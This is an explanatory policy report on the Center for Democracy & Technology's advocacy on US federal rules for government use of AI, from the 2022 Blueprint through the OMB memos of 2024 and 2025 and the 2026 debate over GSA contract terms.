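# The Center for Democracy & Technology on US federal AI policy and government use of AI

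## CDT and the first White House AI policies, 2022 to 2023

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. In *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), CDT's president and chief executive told a Senate committee that its work includes commercial data practices, government surveillance, online content moderation, and the technology that schools and public services use. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to all of these subjects.

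President Joe Biden's White House set out its approach to AI in two main documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) and Executive Order 14110 (October 2023). The Blueprint offered advice, and in the months after its release CDT pressed the White House to turn that advice into binding policy. The executive order then gave federal agencies instructions.

### The organization and its work

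CDT tries to change policy mostly by writing and speaking to policymakers. In *CDT's Spotlight on AI* (2023), an email to supporters, it described direct advocacy to federal agencies, Congress and the White House, alongside work with companies. This advocacy usually takes the form of comments on draft policies, research reports, testimony and joint letters with other organizations.

Two CDT teams work on government AI. The older one began in spring 2021 and grew out of earlier work on student privacy. Its founding FAQ, *Equity in Civic Technology Project*, is written for officials who make policy and run programs at every level of government. The team does not oppose government technology as such, and the FAQ's examples of good uses include limited data sharing that lets a caseworker see a foster child's school record. CDT announced the newer team, the AI Governance Lab, in October 2023,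 a week before Biden's executive order. CDT's newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up* named Miranda Bogen and Kevin Bankston as the Lab's leaders. The Lab works with AI companies and standards initiatives, supports public interest advocates and advises policymakers.

CDT's income in 2024 was about $10.5 million, according to unaudited figures in its *Financials*. Foundations gave 56% of it and corporations 24%. One of the foundations is Packard, whose grant record, *Center for Democracy and Technology*, lists $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025 for general support. The same record dates CDT's founding to 1994. The corporate share matters because CDT advises on rules for technology. CDT states that its funders have no influence or control over its priorities or research.

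### How the White House directs agencies on AI

In this section, a blueprint is a statement of principles without legal force. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it, but a later president can revoke it. Executive orders tend to be general, so the detail often comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. An OMB memorandum is a policy that binds federal agencies and can specify who must do what by when. A use case inventory is an agency's list of its AI uses, which it must publish each year. These inventories are a main way for outsiders such as CDT to learn which systems an agency runs.

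The inventories began under President Donald Trump. Executive Order 13960 of December 3, 2020 (Federal Register 2020) set nine principles for government AI. Agencies' AI was to have a clear purpose and be lawful, accurate, safe, understandable, traceable, regularly monitored, transparent and accountable. OMB had 180 days to publish a roadmap for the policies to put these principles into practice. Each agency had to inventory its current and planned uses of AI every year, check existing systems against the order, and fix or retire any that fell short.

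The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, AI in common commercial products such as word processors, or research and development. Agencies could also keep classified and sensitive uses off their lists. A standard final clause denied the public any right to enforce the order in court.

Agencies published their first inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*. The requirement has lasted, partly because Congress wrote it into law in the Advancing American AI Act. In late 2026 the Commerce Department still keeps an inventory, now called the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*.

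### The Blueprint and the case for making it binding

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, after a year of hearings, meetings and written submissions. In the announcement, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, three OSTP officials, set out five protections for everyone in the United States:

- **Safe and effective systems.** People should have protection from systems that are unsafe or do not work.
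- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Algorithms should not discriminate, and designers and users should treat people equitably.
- **Data privacy.** Systems should have built-in protections against abusive data practices, and people should have a say over how others use their data.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
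- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly fix problems.

A technical companion gave concrete steps for each protection. The officials wanted product managers to use the framework as a checklist and legislators to write it into law. They promised that the federal government would start with its own practices.

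The Blueprint was not enforceable. The National Law Review quoted its disclaimer that it was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and created no legal right against the government. Someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm could cite the Blueprint in a complaint but could not sue under it. The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* reported that the document set out no specific enforcement actions.

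Givens still welcomed the Blueprint. In a collection of reactions from the White House (2022), she called it "an important step in recognizing the ways in which algorithmic systems can deepen inequality." She praised its attention to the different ways discrimination can occur, its challenge to irrelevant uses of data, and its practical examples for companies and agencies. But she said, in remarks that SC Magazine summarized, that it could have been more effective if it had rested on a federal privacy law. The United States had no comprehensive one, so the data privacy principle had little general law behind it. Givens also said the government could, without waiting for Congress, reform how it buys technology and oversee how agencies use it.

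She developed the second point on March 8, 2023, before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Her evidence came from hiring software and from three uses of automated systems that had gone wrong in public services.

The first was identity checks. Several states used facial recognition to match an applicant's selfie against a driver's license photo. People with older phones or little practice taking selfies failed the match and waited days or weeks for a human to verify them. The second, fraud detection, had done more damage. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS, which wrongly marked 20,000 to 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent, in part because of errors in linking databases. The state took wages and bank balances from some of these people, and some went bankrupt. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement after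 seven years of litigation. Her last example was software that decides who qualifies for benefits and how much they receive. CDT had already published research on such software.

Givens reported that advocates wanted a rapid appeal to a human before an agency garnishes anyone's wages, since a later correction may come too late. She asked the federal government to continue the work on OMB guidance and inventories without delay, and to give more resources to the office that coordinates federal AI policy. She also suggested that agencies consider how to draw on the Blueprint and on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but she did not ask the government to make either one compulsory.

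States ran most of the failed American systems in her examples, which posed a problem for federal policy. An OMB memorandum binds federal agencies, so it would not cover a system like MiDAS. The federal government can influence such systems mainly through conditions on its funding or guidance from the department that funds the program.

On August 3, 2023, the Center for American Progress (2023), CDT and seven other groups made a broader request in a letter to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris about the executive order that the White House was preparing. The other signers were the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the NAACP, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and UnidosUS. They asked Biden to make the Blueprint's five principles binding on all federal agencies, contractors and grantees, including states and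 cities that buy automated systems with federal grants. They argued that the government should not use a system until someone had shown that it was "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory." That standard would put the burden of proof on the agency before it deployed a system, which the Blueprint alone did not do.

The signers wanted the president to make the principles mandatory, because they did not think OMB could do so by itself. OMB was already drafting guidance, and they wanted it to tell agencies how to apply the principles. They also wanted agencies to assess every AI tool under the NIST framework and publish summaries, but held that compliance with a risk framework could not replace a policy built on people's rights. Givens gave another reason in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms*, saying that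 rules for the government's own AI would serve as a model for the private sector and for other countries.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It runs 36 pages in the Federal Register, and much of it covers competition, workers, health care, the testing of powerful models and other matters beyond the government's own use of AI. The instructions on agencies' own use are mainly in section 10.1.

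OMB had 60 days to convene a council of agencies and 150 days to issue guidance, which became memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. The guidance had to require each agency to appoint, within another 60 days, a Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks. It also had to set minimum practices for any AI that affects people's rights or safety, and to name specific uses that agencies must presume to have such effects. Without that presumption, each agency would decide for itself, case by case, whether its system was risky enough to need safeguards.

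In his order, Biden listed six practices for OMB to include "where appropriate" and attributed them to the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Agencies would consult the public, assess data quality, look for and reduce discrimination, give notice of AI use, monitor systems after deployment, and offer human consideration and remedies to people who receive an adverse decision.

A comparison with the August letter gives a mixed result.

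| What the coalition asked for | What the order provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The five principles as binding policy for agencies | Minimum practices, partly from the Blueprint, for AI that affects rights or safety | Partly met |
| The same rules for contractors | OMB recommendations on applying the practices to purchased AI, and a later mechanism to align contracts | Partly met |
| The same rules for state and local grantees | A federal plan and guidance on automated systems in certain state-run benefits programs | Partly met |
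| Agency plans in 90 days and full implementation in a year | OMB guidance in 150 days, with agency duties to follow | Not met |
| A White House coordinating body | A White House AI Council, and a separate council of agencies under OMB | Met |
| Fuller inventories and yearly progress reports | Yearly OMB instructions to expand reporting on risk, and public reporting on compliance | Largely met |
| No exemption for law enforcement or national security | National security systems outside the agency council's remit; a report on AI in criminal justice | Not met |
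| Data minimization standards for agencies | A review of personal data that agencies buy, and a public inquiry into privacy assessments | Not met |

The first row matters most. Four of the five principles have a recognizable counterpart among the six practices, though some are narrower. "Notice and explanation" became notice alone, and the list keeps the right to human consideration after a bad decision but drops the right to opt out. The fifth principle, data privacy, has no counterpart in the list. Biden dealt with it in a separate section that mostly ordered studies, guidelines and research, so Givens's 2022 point about the missing privacy law still applied. CDT had repeated that point days before the signing, when its newsletter reported that it had urged Congress to pass comprehensive privacy legislation as a foundation of AI governance.

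The order's provisions on state benefits went further than the table shows. The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan on how states and localities use automated systems in the programs it administers, and the plan had to address notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Agriculture had the same deadline to issue guidance for its own benefit programs, which had to cover human review and the auditing of individual decisions. These safeguards are close to those Givens had discussed in March. However, they applied only to the two departments' programs, which do not include unemployment insurance, where MiDAS had caused harm.

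CDT's recorded reaction was favorable and brief. On the morning of the signing, it posted that the order marked "a new milestone" in the administration's efforts, and the White House (2023) later reprinted the post. The post referred readers to a fact sheet because the order was not yet out. Givens said a little more in LeadDev's *What you need to know about Biden's AI executive order* (2023). She found it notable that the administration had addressed both the emerging risks of foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT) and the ways AI was already affecting people's rights. Neither statement covers the August requests individually, so the verdicts in the table are not CDT's.

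Some of CDT's partners were more explicit about the order's limits. Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called it vital but "only a first step" in *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*. In December, several of the August signers called the order "a strong start" in joint comments to OMB, published by Public Knowledge (2023). Deb Raji, a Mozilla fellow and member of the advisory committee of CDT's new Lab, told LeadDev that an executive order allows only limited enforcement, and expected companies to challenge this one in court.

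The Washington Times (2023) reported complaints from technology companies and free-market advocates that the order could smother innovation and hold the United States back in the global AI race. Its article led with the requirement that companies share AI test results with the government, which is separate from the rules for agencies. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward," and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed parts of it.

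Sorelle Friedler, who had helped write the Blueprint, and two colleagues from Data & Society argued in *How the AI executive order and OMB memo introduce accountability* (2023) that Congress still had to put the protections into law. A later president can revoke an executive order, and Trump repealed this one in January 2025. The Center for American Progress condemned the repeal in *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*.

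## CDT and the 2024 rules for federal agencies

OMB published a draft of its policy on agencies' use of AI on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. It received 208 written comments, according to its public response, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). On March 28, 2024, OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply the policy's minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

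CDT won some of the transparency it had asked for. It had less success in widening the range of organizations that had to comply.

### How the rules would apply to a benefits tool

Suppose a federal agency buys software trained on past decisions to score benefit applications and recommend approval or denial. The training matters because OMB's definition of AI excluded systems that only follow rules written by people. A program that compared an applicant's income with a fixed limit would fall outside M-24-10, even if it wrongly turned people away.

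The agency first has to classify the tool. OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting purposes includes deciding who is eligible for critical government services. The agency's Chief AI Officer can overturn the presumption, but only with a written risk assessment of that system in its context. The main question is whether the tool's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A tool that recommends denials would probably count as rights-impacting. If the agency used it only to assign files to caseworkers, the officer would have a better argument for excluding it. OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023) required only that the output be "a basis" for the decision, so the final definition was narrower.

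The agency then completes an impact assessment. It states the benefit it expects, such as shorter waits, and how it will measure that benefit. It also records who could suffer if the tool fails, where the data came from, and how well the data represent the people who apply. If the vendor will not share its data, the agency must at least get an adequate description of it. OMB told agencies not to use a tool unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

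The agency then tests the tool in conditions close to real use. If the agency cannot see the code, it can submit sample applications and study the results. An office that did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment and the tests. Because the tool is rights-impacting, the agency must also check whether the tool performs worse for some demographic groups and consult the communities it affects.

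The agency must describe the tool in plain language in its use case inventory and give reasonable notice to people who deal with the service. When the tool contributes to a denial, the agency must tell the applicant, provide a contact and explain any right to appeal. It must also offer timely human review where practicable, and can use an existing appeals process for this.

An applicant can also opt out and have a person handle the application, where practicable. OMB exempted AI from this requirement if agencies use it solely to deal with fraud or cybersecurity incidents or to conduct criminal investigations. If a federal agency ran a fraud detection system like Michigan's MiDAS, people would generally have a right to notice and human review, but not to opt out beforehand.

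The Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for the tool only after finding, in writing, that the practice would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." OMB does not have to approve the waiver, but the officer must report it to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons.

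An agency could instead ask OMB, before October 15, 2024, for an extension of up to one year. A full extension would have lasted until December 2025, months after OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, so a tool with one might never have had to meet the 2024 practices.

Once the tool is running, the agency monitors it and repeats the real-world tests at least once a year. If the risks become unacceptable and the agency cannot reduce them enough, it must stop using the tool as soon as practicable. It must also stop if it cannot sufficiently mitigate discrimination against a legally protected group. OMB set no specific penalty for agencies that ignored these duties. Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance, but OMB did not think it "necessary or appropriate" to commit to that in advance.

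### What CDT asked for and what OMB changed

CDT (2023) filed comments on the draft on December 5. It welcomed the minimum practices, including impact assessments, opt-outs and consultation, and asked OMB to strengthen the policy around them. In January 2024 it joined eight other groups in a shorter list of requests, CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*. The others were the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for American Progress, Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Leadership Conference, the Legal Defense Fund and Upturn. The groups credited each request to the organizations that made it, and some requests did not come from CDT.

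**OMB partly met CDT's requests on law enforcement and immigration.** CDT wanted the list of presumed rights-impacting uses to cover more of the work of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigates civil violations as well as crimes. OMB added risk assessments related to immigration status and forecasts of people's migration, but not the use of credit bureaus, which CDT had also requested.

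The ACLU and others asked OMB to reconsider the exceptions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. OMB refused because Biden's order had reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum. Agencies could still keep sensitive law enforcement information out of their public inventories. In its statement on the final policy, the ACLU praised the broad list of covered uses but said these exceptions significantly undercut it.

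CDT asked OMB to make Chief AI Officers responsible for the AI that their agencies fund through grants, including in state programs. It cited local housing authorities that had used federal safety grants to buy surveillance cameras, then used the cameras to monitor and discipline public housing residents. OMB refused, saying that the relevant laws and Biden's order concerned agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set criteria for funding.

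This refusal limited the effect of a change that CDT had requested. OMB added the monitoring of public housing tenants to its list of rights-impacting uses, but the housing authorities in CDT's example were grant recipients, so M-24-10 did not bind them.

**The 2024 rules partly met CDT's requests on waivers.** CDT warned that loose waivers would encourage agencies to skip the safeguards. It wanted a strong presumption against waivers and clear limits on acceptable reasons, which would exclude, for instance, an agency's own delay. It wanted waivers for groups of systems only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked for public explanations of waivers and an annual OMB report on whether agencies were granting them appropriately.

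OMB added the annual certification and the public summaries, and dropped a line in the draft that let a waiver last as long as the agency used the AI. But it kept the two grounds for granting a waiver, and adopted neither the presumption nor the annual report. It also added a ground that let an officer waive opt-outs if they would cause the agency "undue hardship."

Ridhi Shetty, a CDT policy counsel, said in IAPP's *U.S. OMB lays the groundwork for federal AI usage with memo* that it was unclear what checks would apply when an agency sought a waiver from disclosing its AI use. The Brennan Center (2024) objected that in some circumstances agencies had "expansive discretion" to avoid the practices.

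The 2024 rules partly met CDT's recommendations on AI inventories. In the summer of 2023, CDT reviewed agencies' inventories and found that some entries were only one line long, often vague and undated. One entry from the National Institutes of Health read "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats," which does not explain what the AI does. CDT also cited Stanford researchers' finding that about three in four of the agencies that might have had to publish an inventory had not done so.

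CDT advised OMB to require each entry to state:

- what information the system takes in, and what it predicts or decides;
- why the agency uses it, and how it will measure success;
- who uses it, at what stage of a process, and for how long;
- whether it is rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and why;
- whether the agency has waived any minimum practice, with a link to the impact assessment.

It also wanted one searchable inventory for the whole government, with an archive of old entries and a public list of agencies that had not filed. Young required agencies to identify their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses from 2024 onward and to report how they managed the risks. Agencies had to publish totals for uses they did not list individually, including how many affected rights or safety. Intelligence agencies were exempt. OMB left most of the detail to later instructions and rejected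 requests for stricter inventory rules.

The groups' other requests had mixed results:

| Request | Who made it | What OMB did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every use on the rights-impacting list | CDT, ACLU and others | Kept nearly all, but dropped virtual reality training at work | Largely met |
| Make agencies justify AI against non-AI options | CDT and others | Required AI to be "better suited" than alternatives where an agency could not quantify the benefits; the draft said "a good fit" | Partly met |
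| List AI that interferes with union organizing | CDT, Center for American Progress | Did not list it, but told agencies to consult affected workers | Not met |
| Make agencies consider searching for less discriminatory algorithms | CDT and others | Required agencies to mitigate harmful disparities, but not to search for alternatives | Not met |
| Publish impact assessments | CDT, EPIC | Did not require publication | Not met |
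| Require explanations of decisions | ACLU, EPIC and others | Told agencies to follow explanation duties they already had | Not met |
| Require agencies to minimize the data they use | EPIC, Data & Society and others | Added no such practice | Not met |
| Ban emotion recognition and some other uses | EPIC | Refused, but kept emotion detection on the rights-impacting list | Not met |

The change on non-AI options is easy to miss because OMB said in its response only that the draft's language on evidence remained. Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights* called the requirement to explain the choice of AI over alternatives "critical."

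### CDT's research on how agencies buy AI

An agency that buys its AI can carry out the minimum practices only if the vendor cooperates, but OMB made only recommendations on procurement in M-24-10. CDT's researchers addressed this gap in April 2024 in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), drawing on interviews with current and former government employees and with experts from universities, industry and civil society. Such interviews can reveal how a problem arises, but not how common it is across agencies.

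They found that the government had no common definition of AI. Congress had written different definitions into different laws, and Biden's order used one while directing officials to carry out an earlier order that used another. NASA's inspector general had found that NASA staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. An agency that does not recognize a system as AI will not list it or apply the minimum practices to it.

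Agencies also had too few people with the time or expertise to judge vendors. They often relied on the vendor to decide how to measure its product and to do the measuring. A participant in a Government Accountability Office forum said some organizations preferred not to know about bias because knowing could increase their legal risk.

Oversight after the purchase was weak too. Agencies put most of their effort into choosing a vendor, then signed contracts that typically ran for five years. An AI system's performance can change over that time, and some faults appear only in real use. Ending a contract early can interrupt a service or lead to a lawsuit, so an agency may keep a poor system. Contracts also left it unclear whether the agency or the vendor had to remedy harm the system caused to people. In its December comments, CDT had quoted a draft of the report, according to which every expert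 interviewed doubted that agencies were meaningfully planning to monitor AI after buying it.

Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues recommended that agencies buying AI send vendors a standard questionnaire about responsible AI, have lawyers review every contract that involves AI, test products before choosing one, and pay independent auditors to check performance during the contract. They also recommended that Congress adopt a broader, consistent definition of AI. They repeated CDT's advice on inventories, asking OMB to challenge agencies that claimed too many exemptions and to put all the inventories in one place.

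On April 29, CDT (2024) gave OMB more detail about the evidence vendors should provide. Vendors should define what they tested and break down the results by factors such as race, gender and disability. They should also supply individual test questions and answers, because an average can hide the errors that matter most to an agency. Ideally, they would let agencies try their own examples before signing a contract. The agency in the benefits example could run old applications through the tool and compare its recommendations with the correct decisions.

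### The case against more procedure

Two law professors, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Nicholas Bagley of the University of Michigan, argued that added procedure can slow down useful and harmless AI. Opt-outs were one of their examples. An agency has a limited number of caseworkers, so when one of them handles an application by hand for someone who has opted out, others who need the benefit may wait longer.

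CDT's filings answer part of this objection. The safeguards it supported were mainly for uses that affect rights or safety, so an agency would not have to let people opt out of a spell checker. CDT also suggested that NIST develop an impact assessment standard that varied with the level of risk. And it argued that clear guidance at the start would save agencies and OMB work later.

CDT also made other requests that would have added more procedure. It wanted a longer list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, a strong presumption against waivers, a broader definition of AI, and legal review of every contract involving AI, however minor the use. In its December comments, CDT said that searching for a less discriminatory algorithm generally costs little, but it did not estimate what the minimum practices would cost as a whole or how they would affect waiting times.

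The objection is stronger against the draft than against the final policy. OMB narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI, exempted fraud detection from opt-outs, let agencies use their existing appeals processes and gave them four more months to comply. An officer could also waive the opt-out if human handling would make the service less fair or cause the agency undue hardship. A long delay for other claimants could plausibly count as hardship. However, CDT and its partners wanted OMB to restrict this kind of broad discretion.

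## CDT on the 2025 replacement policies and their results

M-24-10 was in force for about a year. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced its 2024 policies with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. CDT thought the text of the new rules kept the core of the old ones. A year later it found that agencies were adopting AI quickly but leaving gaps in the safeguards. The agencies' inventories mostly support that finding, though a blank entry can mean that an agency skipped a safeguard or that it did not report one.

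### From the revocation to the April memos

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The revocation did not cancel what agencies had already done under Biden's order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out, so M-24-10 stayed in place for the time being. On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, ordering a review of the policies he had inherited, instructing OMB to revise its AI memoranda and calling for an AI Action Plan.

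On March 14, CDT (2025) filed comments on the Action Plan. It based its case on Executive Order 13960, from Trump's first term, rather than on Biden's order. The Trump order, which created the inventories, had already committed agencies to AI that protects privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. CDT argued that NIST, large companies and members of both parties in Congress had since accepted the same principles.

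It asked the White House to build six practices into the plan:

- assess the risks of each use, with extra safeguards where AI significantly affects privacy, safety, liberty or legal rights;
- test systems before and after deployment, including for bias;
- keep the Chief AI Officers, their council and the agencies' AI governance boards;
- apply existing privacy and cybersecurity rules to AI, and guard against new risks;
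- seek the public's views on how agencies design and use AI;
- build on the inventories, and give people notice and a chance to appeal in high-risk settings.

CDT also wanted the Justice Department to accept that people accused of crimes have a right to know when AI produced evidence or leads against them. CDT supported an independent body with access to classified information to oversee national security uses of AI, many of which are secret.

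Its strongest language concerned the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then associated with Elon Musk. Press reports had described DOGE using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts. CDT noted this "with deep alarm" and asked the administration to explain how DOGE was using AI, what data it could see and what safeguards applied.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025. Lynne Parker, a White House science official, said the two memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient.

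Most of CDT's requests have some counterpart in M-25-21. OMB kept the Chief AI Officers, the council, the boards and the inventories, along with testing, impact assessments and appeals. It dropped the requirement to notify affected people and did not make bias testing a separate practice. The overlap does not show that CDT persuaded OMB, because CDT had addressed its comments to a different document, and Congress already required OMB to issue a memorandum on AI and agencies to publish inventories.

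### What changed for the benefits tool

M-25-21 replaces the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories with a single category, high-impact AI. The tool that scores benefit applications would probably still qualify, because OMB presumes that AI used to decide on critical federal benefits is high-impact. The table lists the main changes for the agency that uses the tool.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
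|---|---|---|
| When the presumption applies | AI would "control or significantly influence" the decision | AI output is "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Who can set it aside | The Chief AI Officer, after a written risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Notice of a denial | Tell the applicant that AI contributed | No such practice |
| Opting out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
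| Discrimination | Check whether the tool performs worse for some demographic groups | Describe planned mitigation in the impact assessment, and monitor for possible civil rights violations |
| Affected people | Consult the communities affected | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate |
| Testing after launch | At least once a year | As part of ongoing monitoring, with no fixed interval |
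| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The change in the first row is easy to miss because OMB's 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI also used the words "a principal basis." But in 2024 agencies also had to flag uses that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Suppose a caseworker reads the tool's score together with pay slips and a medical report. The score could significantly influence the caseworker without being a principal basis for the denial.

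The loss of notice may matter more to applicants. OMB still requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. But an applicant who does not know that software recommended the denial has less reason to ask for that review and does not know what to challenge.

OMB also exempted pilots from the minimum practices. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer must certify it, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length, so an agency could try the tool on real applicants for some time before the full rules applied. But the official who accepts the tool's risks must now sign the impact assessment, so a named person is responsible for going ahead.

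If the agency bought the tool through a solicitation issued after October 1, 2025, M-25-22 would also apply. The vendor would then need explicit consent to train its commercial products on the agency's non-public data, such as applicants' files. Brookings says the 2024 purchasing memo lacked this protection.

### The dispute over how much survived

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at CDT, gave the organization's first assessment in Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented in practice* (2025). Anex-Ries said the guidance "maintains core AI governance requirements" on paper, but it was not yet clear how faithfully agencies would follow it. Anex-Ries was encouraged that the White House took AI risks seriously, and contrasted this with the reports about DOGE. Anex-Ries said the outcome would depend on whether OMB got every agency, including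 DOGE, to apply the requirements promptly and openly.

This judgment fits CDT's argument in March that both parties accepted the basic principles for government use of AI. A Republican White House had revoked Biden's order and then kept much of the system OMB had built under it. The ACLU was less reassured. Its senior policy counsel, Cody Venzke, said it would push for stronger protections where the administration had scaled them back.

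Brookings argued more firmly for continuity. It traced a consistent approach from Trump's 2020 order through the Biden years to the new memos, and said agencies' investments in AI staff and oversight would therefore keep their value. But it overstated one improvement by describing public disclosure of waivers as a new requirement, when OMB had already required public summaries in 2024.

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Reviewing only the purchasing memo, M-25-22, Goodman (2025) wrote in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the administration "all but erases" its predecessor's policy. Under Biden, OMB had tried to use the government's buying power to change the whole market. If agencies demanded risk assessments and adversarial testing from vendors, those practices might become standard for private customers too. Goodman found little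 interest in that idea in the new memo, which no longer required alignment with NIST's risk framework and dropped the rules that generative AI vendors must mark synthetic content and disclose information about training data.

The difference in texts explains part of the disagreement. Several safeguards that Goodman found missing from M-25-22, including testing and impact assessments, are agency duties under M-25-21. Her remark that Chief AI Officers had moved from managing risk to speeding up purchases also seems too strong, because OMB makes them responsible in M-25-21 for overseeing compliance with the risk rules.

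But Brookings also covered M-25-22 and still found its continuity with the 2024 purchasing memo "more striking than the change." Brookings gave most weight to competition among vendors, cooperation between agencies and avoiding dependence on one supplier, all of which OMB had kept. Goodman agreed that OMB had even strengthened the measures against dependence on one supplier, but she gave more weight to what agencies had to demand from vendors about risk, and those requirements had changed. They matter more to CDT because its 2024 procurement research had found that agencies often rely on vendors to measure their own products.

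*Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes AI guidance layered on top of ordinary procurement law, which leaves agencies and vendors unsure when during a purchase to assess risks and impacts.

### "Woke AI" and the contract terms

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which put speed first and used the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same month Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Trump argued that developers had built political preferences into their models at the expense of accuracy, and that the government should not pay for such products even if it left the private market alone.

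In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed contract terms to carry out this policy. CDT, EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation), EPIC and the Protect Democracy Project filed joint comments against them. EFF's account of the comments covers three provisions:

- Vendors would have to license their AI to the government for "all lawful purposes."
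- A system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies.
- Vendors would have to meet the requirements on ideological neutrality, which EFF calls technologically incoherent.

The groups objected mainly that the law leaves too much room for abuse. EFF argued that the government reads its surveillance powers broadly and finds loopholes in the limits on them, so "lawful" is a weak restriction. The second provision would remove another check by requiring companies to disable their own safeguards whenever those blocked a government request. If the vendor of the benefits tool had a policy against denying applications without human review, and had built the tool to refuse such requests, GSA's draft would apparently let the agency insist that the vendor remove the block.

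There is a reasonable argument for GSA's terms. Congress and the courts decide what agencies can do, and a private company has no democratic mandate to add its own prohibitions. Agencies also need to know that a system they depend on will not refuse a lawful task at a bad moment. The question had become urgent because of a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered agencies to stop using the company's software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The argument is strongest where the law is clear and enforced, and weaker for bulk personal data, because the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law.

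GSA revised its clause, but the dispute continued. On August 3, 2026, CDT, EFF, EPIC and Upturn asked GSA to remove the "unbiased AI" requirements, which they considered ill-defined, according to EPIC's *Government AI Use*. On August 20, the trade publication FedScoop reported that the revision had not fully eased industry's concerns either.

### The first year under M-25-21

On April 22, 2026, shortly after the deadline for the minimum practices, CDT (2026) published a review by Anex-Ries of the first year. According to CDT's summary, agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but often with fewer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressures, resulting in "progress on paper, but gaps in practice." *Deploy First, Ask Later*, an article listed on CDT's *Equity in Civic Technology* page, warns in its subtitle that hasty adoption could waste money and harm people. The inventories can show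 how fast agencies adopted AI and which safeguards they reported, but they don't measure harm to people or wasted money.

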